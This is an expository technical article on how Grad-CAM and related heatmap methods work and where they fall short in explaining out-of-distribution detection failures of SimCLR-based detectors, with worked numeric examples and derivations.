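# Gradient heatmaps as evidence of what self-supervised vision models use, and their limits in explaining out-of-distribution detection failures

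## Contrastive image models and the detectors built on them

A gradient heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image that shows how strongly some number inside a neural network responds to each region. For an image classifier, the obvious choice is the score of a class such as "dog", but many vision models now have no classes. Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task made from the images themselves, without human labels. The result is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector (its embedding). Engineers then use the embedding for other tasks.

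One of those uses is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an image belongs to a class absent from the training data. Images of the training classes are called in-distribution (ID). For example, a medical system trained on images of ten diseases should flag an eleventh rather than label it as one of the ten. OOD detectors sometimes miss unfamiliar classes, and researchers have used heatmaps to try to explain why. Judging these explanations requires knowing what the encoder learned to do and how the detector uses it.

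### Training without labels

Contrastive learning is self-supervised training that pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart the embeddings of different images. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the version that matters most here.

Each training step takes a batch of N images and randomly alters each one twice, giving 2N pictures. By default, an alteration consists of a random crop enlarged back to the original size (and sometimes mirrored), a random colour distortion, and a blur. The encoder, a standard convolutional network called ResNet-50, turns each picture into a vector h of 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projection head, then turns h into a vector z of 128 numbers, and the training loss compares these z vectors.

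The comparison uses cosine similarity, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. For a picture i whose partner from the same original is j, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every other picture in the batch, which means the partner and the 2(N−1) pictures made from other images. With the default batch of 4,096 images, there are 8,190 wrong candidates. The fraction is the partner's share of the sum, so the loss measures how well the model picks out the partner, and it approaches zero as that share approaches one. The program averages the loss over all pairs, in both orders, and adjusts the encoder and the head together to reduce it.

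The temperature τ controls how much differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a picture has similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 to each of two others. At τ = 0.5, the partner accounts for 62% of the total and the loss is 0.47. At τ = 0.1, it accounts for 99.5% and the loss is 0.005, which leaves little to learn from that example. With thousands of candidates, the partner's share changes, and the best τ has to be found by experiment. Chen and colleagues evaluated their embeddings with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the probe reached 64.4% accuracy at τ = 0.1, compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

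This procedure uses no labels. The encoder can use any feature that distinguishes one photograph from another and survives the alterations, so the choice of alterations largely determines which features are useful for the encoder to learn. Cropping makes an object's position and scale less useful for identifying the matching picture. Colour distortion does the same for hue and brightness, and blur does the same for fine sharpness.

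Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. They conjectured that a network trained on crops alone uses colour as a shortcut, a feature that works on the training data but isn't the one people intended it to learn. Raising the colour distortion from one-eighth to full strength improved probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but made an ordinary supervised classifier slightly worse.

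A SimCLR encoder can still retain plenty of information about the alterations used in training, because the loss requires indifference to them only in z, the output of the projection head. After training, users discard the head and keep the encoder's output, h. Chen and colleagues found that probe accuracy was more than ten points higher with h than with z, and they suspected that the head was discarding information that h retains. To check, they added rotation and noise to the training alterations, then trained small networks to identify from h or z which alteration a picture had undergone. For rotation, where guessing gives 25%, the networks were right 67.6% of the time from h and 25.6% from z. For noise, where guessing gives 50%, they were right 99.5% of the time from h and 59.6% from z.

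### From an encoder to a detector

Building a detector on such an encoder requires no further training. The detector stores the frozen encoder's embeddings of the ID training images. It then gives each new image an OOD score, typically based on how far its embedding lies from the stored ones, and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Held-out ID images are enough to set the threshold, so the method needs no class labels or OOD examples.

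Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) gave the reasoning behind this design in *SSD*. If self-supervised training picks up the important content of the ID images, images that lack this content should land far away. This assumes that contrastive training learns that content, which the loss does not guarantee.

Their detector, also called SSD, trains with the SimCLR loss and scores an image by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean:

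$$s(x) = (e - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e - \mu)$$

Here e is the encoder output h rescaled to length one, μ is the mean of the training embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ divides the squared displacement along each principal direction by the variance in that direction. A displacement of a given size therefore counts more in directions where the training embeddings vary less.

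Sehwag and colleagues defended this rescaling with a test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. They examined the directions one at a time and found that those with the largest variance dominate ordinary Euclidean distance but do the least to separate the two datasets. They also tried dividing the training embeddings into several clusters, each with its own mean, but a single cluster worked best with features from the network's last block. Fraunhofer's *Is it all a cluster game?* offers the explanation that SimCLR groups images more finely than by class, that its clusters overlap, and that distance from one global centre works competitively.

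A mean and a covariance describe a roughly bell-shaped cloud well, and embeddings need not form one. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on the embeddings of each class, and the embeddings failed it. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It sorts the training embeddings by Euclidean distance from the new one and takes the distance to the k-th nearest:

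$$r_k(x) = \lVert e - e_{(k)} \rVert$$

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. With k above 1, a single stray training image near a strange input cannot make that input look familiar. The threshold can be set from the same stored embeddings. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), for instance, computes this distance for every reference image, sorts the distances and sets the threshold so that a chosen fraction of them lies above it.

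Sun and colleagues trained their own encoders with labels. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) applied both scores to SimCLR encoders trained without labels. Other label-free scores include CADet, by Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), which alters the test image many times and measures how similar the copies are to one another and to copies of held-out images.

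### Measuring a detector

Two figures recur in this literature, and five images are enough to show how each works. Imagine a detector whose training classes are cats and dogs, with these invented scores:

| Image | Status | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | ID | 1 |
| Dog | ID | 2 |
| Dog behind wet glass | ID | 4 |
| Fox | OOD | 3 |
| Truck | OOD | 5 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. The two OOD images and three ID images form six pairs. The truck scores higher than all three ID images, and the fox scores higher than two but lower than the dog behind glass, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Chance is 50%, and a lower AUROC means OOD images tend to look more typical than ID images.

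Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on a threshold. It is the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true-positive rate, and lower is better. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts OOD images as the positives. The toy detector must then flag both the fox and the truck, which lowers its threshold to 3. It also wrongly flags the dog behind glass, one of the three ID images, so its FPR95 is 33%. Sun and colleagues count ID images as the positives. The detector must then accept all three pets, and it also accepts the fox, one of the two OOD images, so its FPR95 is 50%. The AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same one. A detector that scores at random has an FPR95 of 95% under either convention.

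### Far, near and adjacent

A high AUROC means little unless the reader knows which images the detector had to tell apart. When CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, Zhang and colleagues class handwritten digits, street-view house numbers, textures and scenery as far OOD, and CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show individual objects, as near OOD. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same lists. ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide the test sets by content in this way, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how hard detectors found them, and "near" therefore partly means "difficult" for ImageNet.

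Label-free detectors do very well on far OOD. With CIFAR-10 as ID, SSD reached an AUROC of 99.6% with house-number images as OOD and 90.6% with CIFAR-100 as OOD. A supervised network evaluated with the same scoring method had the same two AUROCs. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, SSD's AUROC fell to 69.6% and the supervised network's to 55.3%.

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) report less favorable results in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*. They trained encoders with MoCo, another label-free contrastive method, and used a Mahalanobis score that does draw on class labels. The MoCo encoder did better than an ordinary classifier at detecting house numbers (90.8% to 89.1%) but worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images (78.4% to 87.5%). With a density score that used no labels, its result on house numbers fell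 to 57.4%. Results like these make it hard to attribute success or failure to an encoder without specifying the score used with it.

Yang and colleagues object that far and near tests both leave a gap. House numbers differ from photographs of animals in almost every respect, so a detector can separate them using features unrelated to the classes. They propose adjacent OOD, which trains on a random 75% of the classes in a single dataset and treats the remaining 25% as unfamiliar. In Stanford Cars, each class is a make, model and year, so the detector has to distinguish cars of unseen classes from other cars. In a dataset of facial expressions, the same face may appear on both sides of the split with a different expression.

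The test is deliberately severe, and Yang and colleagues concede that label-free detectors remain useful where only near and far OOD images are likely. They also report decent results for SimCLR on adjacent splits of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, probably because those classes look less alike. But they make a good case for taking the test seriously, because new classes can appear after any dataset is collected. A disease that emerges next year, for example, may closely resemble those in a dataset assembled today.

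### What "the model attends to the mouth" can mean

A heatmap might help show why such a detector fails. Yang and colleagues print one for a SimCLR encoder in a detector that missed unfamiliar facial expressions, and they point to the lack of a strong gradient around the eyebrows and mouth. They made the map with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to score image regions. Readers naturally describe such a map as "the model does not attend to the mouth", but that sentence can mean at least three different things.

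It may be a claim about sensitivity, meaning that some output of the model changes when the pixels around the mouth change. Such a claim is about one region and one output number, and someone has to choose that number. This reading is the closest to what a gradient measures, at least for very small changes.

The claim may be that the embedding encodes something visible at the mouth, such as whether the person is smiling. A linear probe can test for this. High sensitivity at the mouth is not enough to show it, because the embedding could be responding to a moustache and contain no information about expression. The embedding could also encode a smile despite low sensitivity at the mouth, because a smile changes the cheeks and eyes too, and the encoder may detect it there.

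The sentence may instead mean that the detector's score changes with that information. An embedding can encode expression in a direction that the score gives almost no weight, and the two scores above weight directions differently. Sehwag and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve faces. On the hard pairing of CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, they gave the scoring formula five examples of each OOD class without changing the encoder's training, and AUROC rose from 69.6% to 78.3%. With about a thousand OOD images, it reached 89.4%. Much of the information that separated the two datasets was therefore already in the embedding, but the original score used it poorly.

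The difference between encoding information and using it matters most to anyone trying to fix a detector. If the embedding doesn't encode expression, no score computed from the embedding can recover it, and the encoder needs different training. If the embedding does encode expression, a better score may be enough.

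## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. The most direct heatmap shows the gradient of a single network output, called the target, with respect to every pixel. For a classifier, the target is usually a class score.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified this by comparison with a linear model. If a class score S were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

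$$S(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each pixel has three entries in w, one for each colour channel c. The map keeps the largest in absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_c |w_{ijc}|$$

Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The approximation also holds only for small changes. If a dog's ears have already raised the "dog" score about as far as they can, the gradient there may be close to zero, even though painting over the ears would lower the score a lot.

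Pixel-level maps also tend to look like scattered noise, and they change little from one class to another. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that a refined version of the pixel gradient gave nearly the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer" in a photograph of a cat and a dog. Their method computes the gradient at a layer deep inside the network instead of at the pixels.

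### From layer to overlay

Grad-CAM requires the user to choose a layer and a target. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and A^k_ij, the activation of channel k at row i and column j, is the strength of the response at that position. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because it responds to things like object parts and still preserves position, which the fully connected layers after it do not. The calculation goes back only as far as the chosen layer, so it does not account for how the network computed the activations from the pixels.

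The target y can be any number that the network computes from that layer by differentiable steps. Selvaraju and colleagues used the score of a class before softmax, the operation that turns class scores into probabilities. Some programs use the probability itself, as Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, noticed. The two targets can give different maps. With S_c for the score of class c and p_c for its probability, the gradient of the probability, which Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, write out, is

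$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_m p_m \frac{\partial S_m}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

Softmax sums over all classes, so a map for the probability of "dog" also depends on the evidence for "cat". An encoder without classes has no obvious target, so the user has to construct one.

The program runs the image through the network and then works backwards from y to the chosen layer. This gives a gradient for every cell of every channel, which Grad-CAM averages within each channel:

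$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight α_k is a single number for the whole channel, so the average discards any difference between positions in how the channel affects the target. The next step adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$$

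Adding the channels hides which of them contributed. If one channel adds 3 at a cell and another subtracts 3, their sum is zero, the same as at a cell where no channel responded.

ReLU then sets negative cells to zero, which removes all net evidence against the target. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that these cells probably belong to other objects. Their ImageNet test supports this, since the error rate in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98% without ReLU. This is a good reason to use ReLU for finding a named object, but it is little evidence for using it when the target is not a class score, because negative values may then be just as interesting. Selvaraju and colleagues also map the regions that lower the score by reversing the sign of the gradients.

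Finally, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the image by blending neighbouring cells (bilinear interpolation), rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and colours them. The resulting heatmap contains no more information than the grid, and it no longer shows how large the original values were.

### What averaging loses

A single channel on a 2×2 grid is enough to show the problem with averaging. Suppose its activations and gradients are

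$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The channel is active only in the top-left cell, where the gradient is positive, so a stronger activation there would raise the target. But the average gradient over the four cells is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the activation of 4 by −0.5 and gets −2, which ReLU sets to zero, so the map is blank in the one cell that supports the target.

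Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the averaging step. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, the top-left cell gets 4 × 1 = +4. This is exactly what its activation contributes to the target if the rest of the network is a single fully connected layer, whose output is a weighted sum of all the activations plus a constant. The gradients are then the layer's weights, so setting the top-left activation to zero would lower the target by 4.

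The error can also go the other way. If every gradient is reversed in sign, the average becomes +0.5 and Grad-CAM gives the cell +2, although the response there lowers the target by 4. Averaging gives each channel a single weight, which either keeps the signs of all its activations or flips them all.

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object, and report an error of zero for HiResCAM and more than zero for Grad-CAM in every class. This adds nothing to their proof, because they defined the correct map as the one that HiResCAM computes. Their survey is more informative. They showed workers both maps for 250 image-class pairs, with five workers answering each question. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers rated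 Grad-CAM as more focused, and 13% chose HiResCAM. So the map that matched the calculation less well often looked better to people. On chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### Why the problem disappears in a ResNet

These comparisons don't carry over to the networks that most contrastive encoders use. A standard ResNet ends with global average pooling, which replaces each channel of the last grid with its mean:

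$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}$$

Everything after that point uses only these means. If the target is some function f of them, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on i or j, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, and the mixed gradients in the example above cannot occur in this layer. Averaging equal gradients does not change them, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. Draelos and Carin knew this and, to avoid it, replaced the pooling in their networks with an extra convolutional layer and a fully connected layer that has a separate weight for each position.

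If f is also linear, with weights w_k and a constant b, the map before ReLU divides the score exactly among the cells:

$$\sum_i\sum_j\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\right) = y - b$$

Class Activation Mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, computes the same map from the classifier's weights, apart from the constant factor 1/Z. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) calls Grad-CAM a heuristic without solid theoretical backing. That is fair for networks in general but too sweeping for a ResNet classifier with one linear layer after the pooling, when the target is the score before softmax.

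Only part of this result holds for a contrastive encoder. SimCLR's embedding h is the pooled output of its ResNet, so the two methods agree for any target computed from h. But distance and cosine similarity are not linear functions of h, so the heatmap's cells do not add up to these targets. The heatmap then describes only how small changes in the activations affect the target.

The gradients are equal across cells only in the grid that feeds directly into the pooling, which is the output of the last residual block. In earlier layers, they can differ from cell to cell, and the averaging problem returns.

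### How much detail the grid can hold

A standard ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its input five times before its final pooling layer, so an image of 224×224 pixels becomes a 7×7 grid. In *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a grid of this size, with 2,048 channels, to make heatmaps for photographs of birds.

Smaller images leave far less to work with:

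| Image width in pixels | Final grid | Cells in the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 7×7 | 49 |
| 64 | 2×2 | 4 |
| 32 | 1×1 | 1 |

For a 64-pixel image, the heatmap consists of four numbers, one for each quarter of the picture. If a face fills the image, each lower quarter contains half the mouth, part of the chin and a cheek, so the heatmap cannot separate these features. Bilinear enlargement hides this because a map blended from four numbers looks as smooth as one blended from forty-nine.

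A standard ResNet-50 reduces a 32×32-pixel CIFAR image to a 1×1 grid, which leaves no spatial information. Researchers therefore usually change the start of the network for such small images. For instance, Arrighi and colleagues used smaller filters in the first layer of their CIFAR-10 network. Versions that also skip the first two halvings of resolution end with a 4×4 grid.

Even a 14×14 grid can be too coarse for thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps of that size as a starting point for outlining objects, and suspected that the coarse grid was why the maps missed some bicycles.

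Earlier layers have finer grids but produce worse Grad-CAM maps. In a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM located the cat and the dog correctly throughout the last set of blocks, which share one grid size, but failed in earlier sets with finer grids. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) describes a ResNet that gets more detail by keeping a 28×28 grid to the end. Grad-CAM maps from the earlier stages were noisier in that network too.

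Enlarging the grid and laying it over the photograph assumes that each cell reflects the patch of image beneath it. But a cell deep in the network also receives information from well outside its patch, so even a fine grid would not make the heatmap a map of pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the assumption "a huge leap of trust", but partly defends it because convolutional networks keep information roughly in place. That defence seems right for an object that fills a third of the picture, but it is much less safe for something as small as an eyebrow.

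### What normalisation hides

The last piece of arithmetic rescales each map separately. *MinMaxCAM* (2021), a paper on locating objects, gives the usual formula:

$$\hat{L}_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

The strongest cell in every image becomes 1 and the weakest becomes 0, whatever their original values. For example, these two maps become identical:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.002 & 0.001 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 200 & 100 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

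Normalising a Grad-CAM heatmap removes its absolute scale, so a map computed from tiny gradients or activations can look the same as one computed from much larger ones. Lerma and Lucas mention a case that arises in practice, where the target is the exponential of a class score instead of the score itself. This multiplies every gradient by the same factor, about 22,000 for a score of 10, but the normalised map doesn't change.

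Subtracting the minimum can also mislead. A map with values 10, 9, 9 and 9 is almost uniform, but after rescaling it has one bright cell and three blank ones. A reader would conclude that the target depends on one corner of the image, when all four corners support it about equally.

A normalised map therefore shows only that one region scores lower than another in the same image, not that the gradient is weak overall. If Yang and colleagues normalised their facial-expression heatmap in the usual way, it shows only that the gradient around the mouth is weak compared with the rest of that face. Showing that it is weak in absolute terms would require comparing the raw values with those from other images for the same target and layer.

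A heatmap's raw values can be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether they could reveal that a predicted object was absent. They made a map for each of a classifier's top five predictions and rejected the prediction if the map's maximum fell below a threshold. These rejections would have been impossible if every maximum had first been rescaled to 1. If a map passed, its highest point had to lie on the object to count as correct. Grad-CAM was correct 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for a competing method.

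Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps still located both animals, which they took as a sign of robustness. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the cat. But the map is harder to use as an explanation of the network's decision, because it was vivid even for a class to which the network gave almost no probability.

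### Variants and the steps they change

Grad-CAM has many descendants, and most of them change how the channels get their weights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ for images in which the target object appears several times or sets off different channels in different places. They imagined a grid of 80 cells and three channels that respond to the object at 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 at those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest response nearly vanishes from the map. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

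$$\alpha_k = \sum_i\sum_j c^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

The coefficients c come from a formula based on higher derivatives and should even out such differences. To test the resulting heatmaps, Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each image by its heatmap, which darkens the regions marked as unimportant, and ran it through the network again. On ImageNet, the network's confidence fell by an average of 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM.

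Lerma and Lucas accept that Grad-CAM++ usually does better than Grad-CAM but dispute the reason. They calculated its coefficients for 10,000 images and found nearly all of them close to ½. Normalisation removes a constant factor, so Grad-CAM++ is effectively Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. They also found errors in the derivation of the formula, which is unstable and produced coefficients as extreme as −1.4 million when its denominator came close to zero. Their explanation is convincing, especially because the Grad-CAM++ paper reports much worse results when negative gradients are included. In a ResNet's last grid, each channel has the same gradient in every cell, so setting negative gradients to zero removes every channel that counts against the target.

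LayerCAM keeps the gradients separate for each cell, as HiResCAM does, but sets the negative ones to zero before multiplying. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) reports that multiplying cell by cell makes maps from earlier layers cover objects better. This fits the algebra, since those are the layers where gradients vary with position.

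These methods give different results on the 2×2 example. The table gives the value of the top-left cell before the final ReLU, first for the original channel and then for the one with all its gradients reversed. The rest of the network is a single fully connected layer, so the correct values are known.

| Method | Original gradients | Reversed gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct contribution | +4 | −4 |
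| Grad-CAM | −2 | +2 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | +1 | +3 |
| LayerCAM | +4 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | +4 | −4 |

Using only positive gradients restores the cell that Grad-CAM blanked out, but it makes the opposite error worse by assigning +3 instead of +2 to a cell that lowers the target.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It masks the image with each channel in turn, runs the masked image through the network and uses the resulting class score as the channel's weight. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) describes a related method, Ablation-CAM, which works inside the network. It replaces one channel at a time with zeros or the channel's average and records how much the score changes. Both methods measure the effect of a large change rather than a tiny one, so a score that has levelled off is less of a problem. But they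 still give each channel a single weight, so they can't represent a channel that raises the class score in one place and lowers it in another. Score-CAM is also slow, requiring 2,048 extra runs per image for the last grid of a ResNet-50, and its masked images may not resemble anything the network saw in training.

Eigen-CAM goes further and dispenses with the target. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, treat the activations in each cell as a list of numbers and find the first principal component, the direction v in which these lists vary most. The map shows how far each cell lies along it:

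$$E_{ij} = \sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}$$

Eigen-CAM's map has the same form as Grad-CAM's weighted sum, with v_k in place of α_k, but v comes from the activations alone. The map is therefore the same for "cat" and "dog", and it would be the same for any OOD score computed from the encoder. It shows where the layer's dominant pattern of activity lies, whether or not the output depends on that pattern. Eigen-CAM is convenient for an encoder without classes because the user doesn't have to choose a target, but without a target it cannot explain why a detector gave an image a low score.

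## Choosing what to explain when the model has no classes

A SimCLR encoder outputs 2,048 coordinates that don't correspond to named classes, so a user who wants a Grad-CAM map has to reduce them to a single number to explain. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls the formula for doing this an explanation target function. Researchers have proposed many such formulas, and two of them can give opposite maps of the same image.

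For the last grid of a ResNet, the choice comes down to one vector. Write F_p for the list of activations in cell p, so that the embedding is the average over the Z cells, h = (1/Z) Σ F_p. If the target is some function f of h, the Grad-CAM map before ReLU is

$$L_p = \frac{1}{Z}\,\nabla f(h)\cdot F_p$$

The features F_p are the same whatever the target. Only the gradient ∇f(h), which holds one weight per channel, changes.

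To compare targets, suppose the grid has two cells and two channels, with features (3, 0) in the left cell and (1, 2) in the right. Average pooling gives h = (2, 1). This example and the zero-sum proof below are new derivations from the Grad-CAM formula, not published results.

### One coordinate, or the length of the embedding

The simplest target is a single coordinate, y = h_k. Its gradient is 1 for channel k and 0 for the others, so the map is that channel's activations divided by Z. For the first coordinate, the two cells score 1.5 and 0.5. The map shows where one pattern occurs, but the user usually doesn't know what the pattern is.

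Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, tested whether such maps become readable when each coordinate is supposed to have its own meaning. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them, with varying pressure on those numbers to capture separate facts. More pressure did not reliably separate the maps. It made the maps of different coordinates more alike on a set of simple shapes (a rank correlation of 0.43) and slightly less alike on handwritten digits (−0.15). Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that a shape's position and size are different facts, but both can be read from its edges.

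Their own method, label-free attribution, treats the embedding as a whole. The target is the dot product between the embedding of a variable image x̃ and a fixed copy of the original embedding:

$$y(\tilde{x}) = h(x)\cdot h(\tilde{x})$$

The program takes the gradient at x̃ = x, so each coordinate's weight is its own value, and inactive coordinates contribute nothing. The resulting map shows which regions support the current embedding. If the attribution method is linear in the target and its scores normally add up to the target minus a baseline, then the label-free scores add up to ‖h‖² minus a baseline. In the two-cell example, the Grad-CAM scores before ReLU are 3 and 2, which add up to exactly 5, the squared length of (2, 1).

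Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 by masking the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the embedding moved. It moved much further than when they masked random pixels, so the high-scoring pixels do matter to the embedding. However, the size of the movement doesn't show what information those pixels carried.

Another target is the squared length, y = ‖h‖². Its gradient is 2h, twice the label-free gradient, so the cells score 6 and 4 and the normalised map is identical. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), a paper on self-supervised training with sparse embeddings, uses the squared length of the projection head's output. For a photograph of a cat with a laptop, much of one model version's map fell on the background, and that version also tended to retrieve pictures of laptops. When the researchers cropped out the laptop, the maps of all the models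 concentrated on the cat. The retrieval results make it plausible that this version was responding to the laptop, because a map of the length alone shows only which regions make the vector longer.

An embedding's length is a poor target for explaining a detector such as SSD. SSD rescales every embedding to length one before scoring it, so the heatmap would explain a quantity that has no effect on the score.

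### Similarity to a second image

Contrastive training adjusts the similarity between pairs of images, so similarity to a second image is a natural target. If the second image has embedding v, the target is

$$y = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

and the map should show which regions make the first image resemble the second. Sammani and colleagues use this as their baseline for pairs. They make one map for each image, in each case differentiating with respect to that image's activations alone.

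In the two-cell example, let v = (1, 0). The similarity is 2/√5, or 0.894, and its gradient is

$$\nabla f(h) = \frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} - y\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\right) \approx (0.089,\,-0.179)$$

The left cell scores +0.134 and the right cell scores −0.134. ReLU sets the negative score to zero, which leaves the right half of the heatmap blank. Setting the right cell's activations to zero changes h to (1.5, 0) and raises the similarity from 0.894 to 1, so the right cell was lowering the similarity. A blank area in the heatmap therefore doesn't show that the encoder ignores that part of the picture.

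The two scores cancel because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Multiplying h by any positive number t leaves it unchanged, so f(th) = f(h). Differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives ∇f(h)·h = 0. The sum of the map is therefore

$$\sum_p L_p = \nabla f(h)\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p F_p = \nabla f(h)\cdot h = 0$$

When cosine similarity is computed directly on pooled features, the map therefore sums to zero before ReLU. Unless every cell is zero, some cells are negative, and ReLU sets those to zero no matter how similar the two images are. The same proof applies to any target that depends only on the direction of h, including the SSD score.

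An image's cosine similarity to its own embedding can't serve as a useful gradient target. The similarity is already at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero and the heatmap is zero everywhere. Label-free attribution uses the dot product instead. RELAX, an earlier method that Lin and colleagues discuss, can use cosine similarity because it masks parts of the image rather than taking a gradient at the original.

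*Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (2019) gives a different map for the same similarity by dividing it exactly among the cells:

$$D_p = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{F_p\cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The left cell now gets 0.671 and the right cell 0.224, which add up to 0.894. The right cell is positive here and negative in the Grad-CAM map, but both maps are correct. The right cell's first feature contributes to the dot product with v, while its second feature lengthens h in a direction in which v has no component. The exact division counts only the contribution to the dot product because it treats the length of h as fixed. Grad-CAM measures the net effect of slightly strengthening the whole cell, which is negative.

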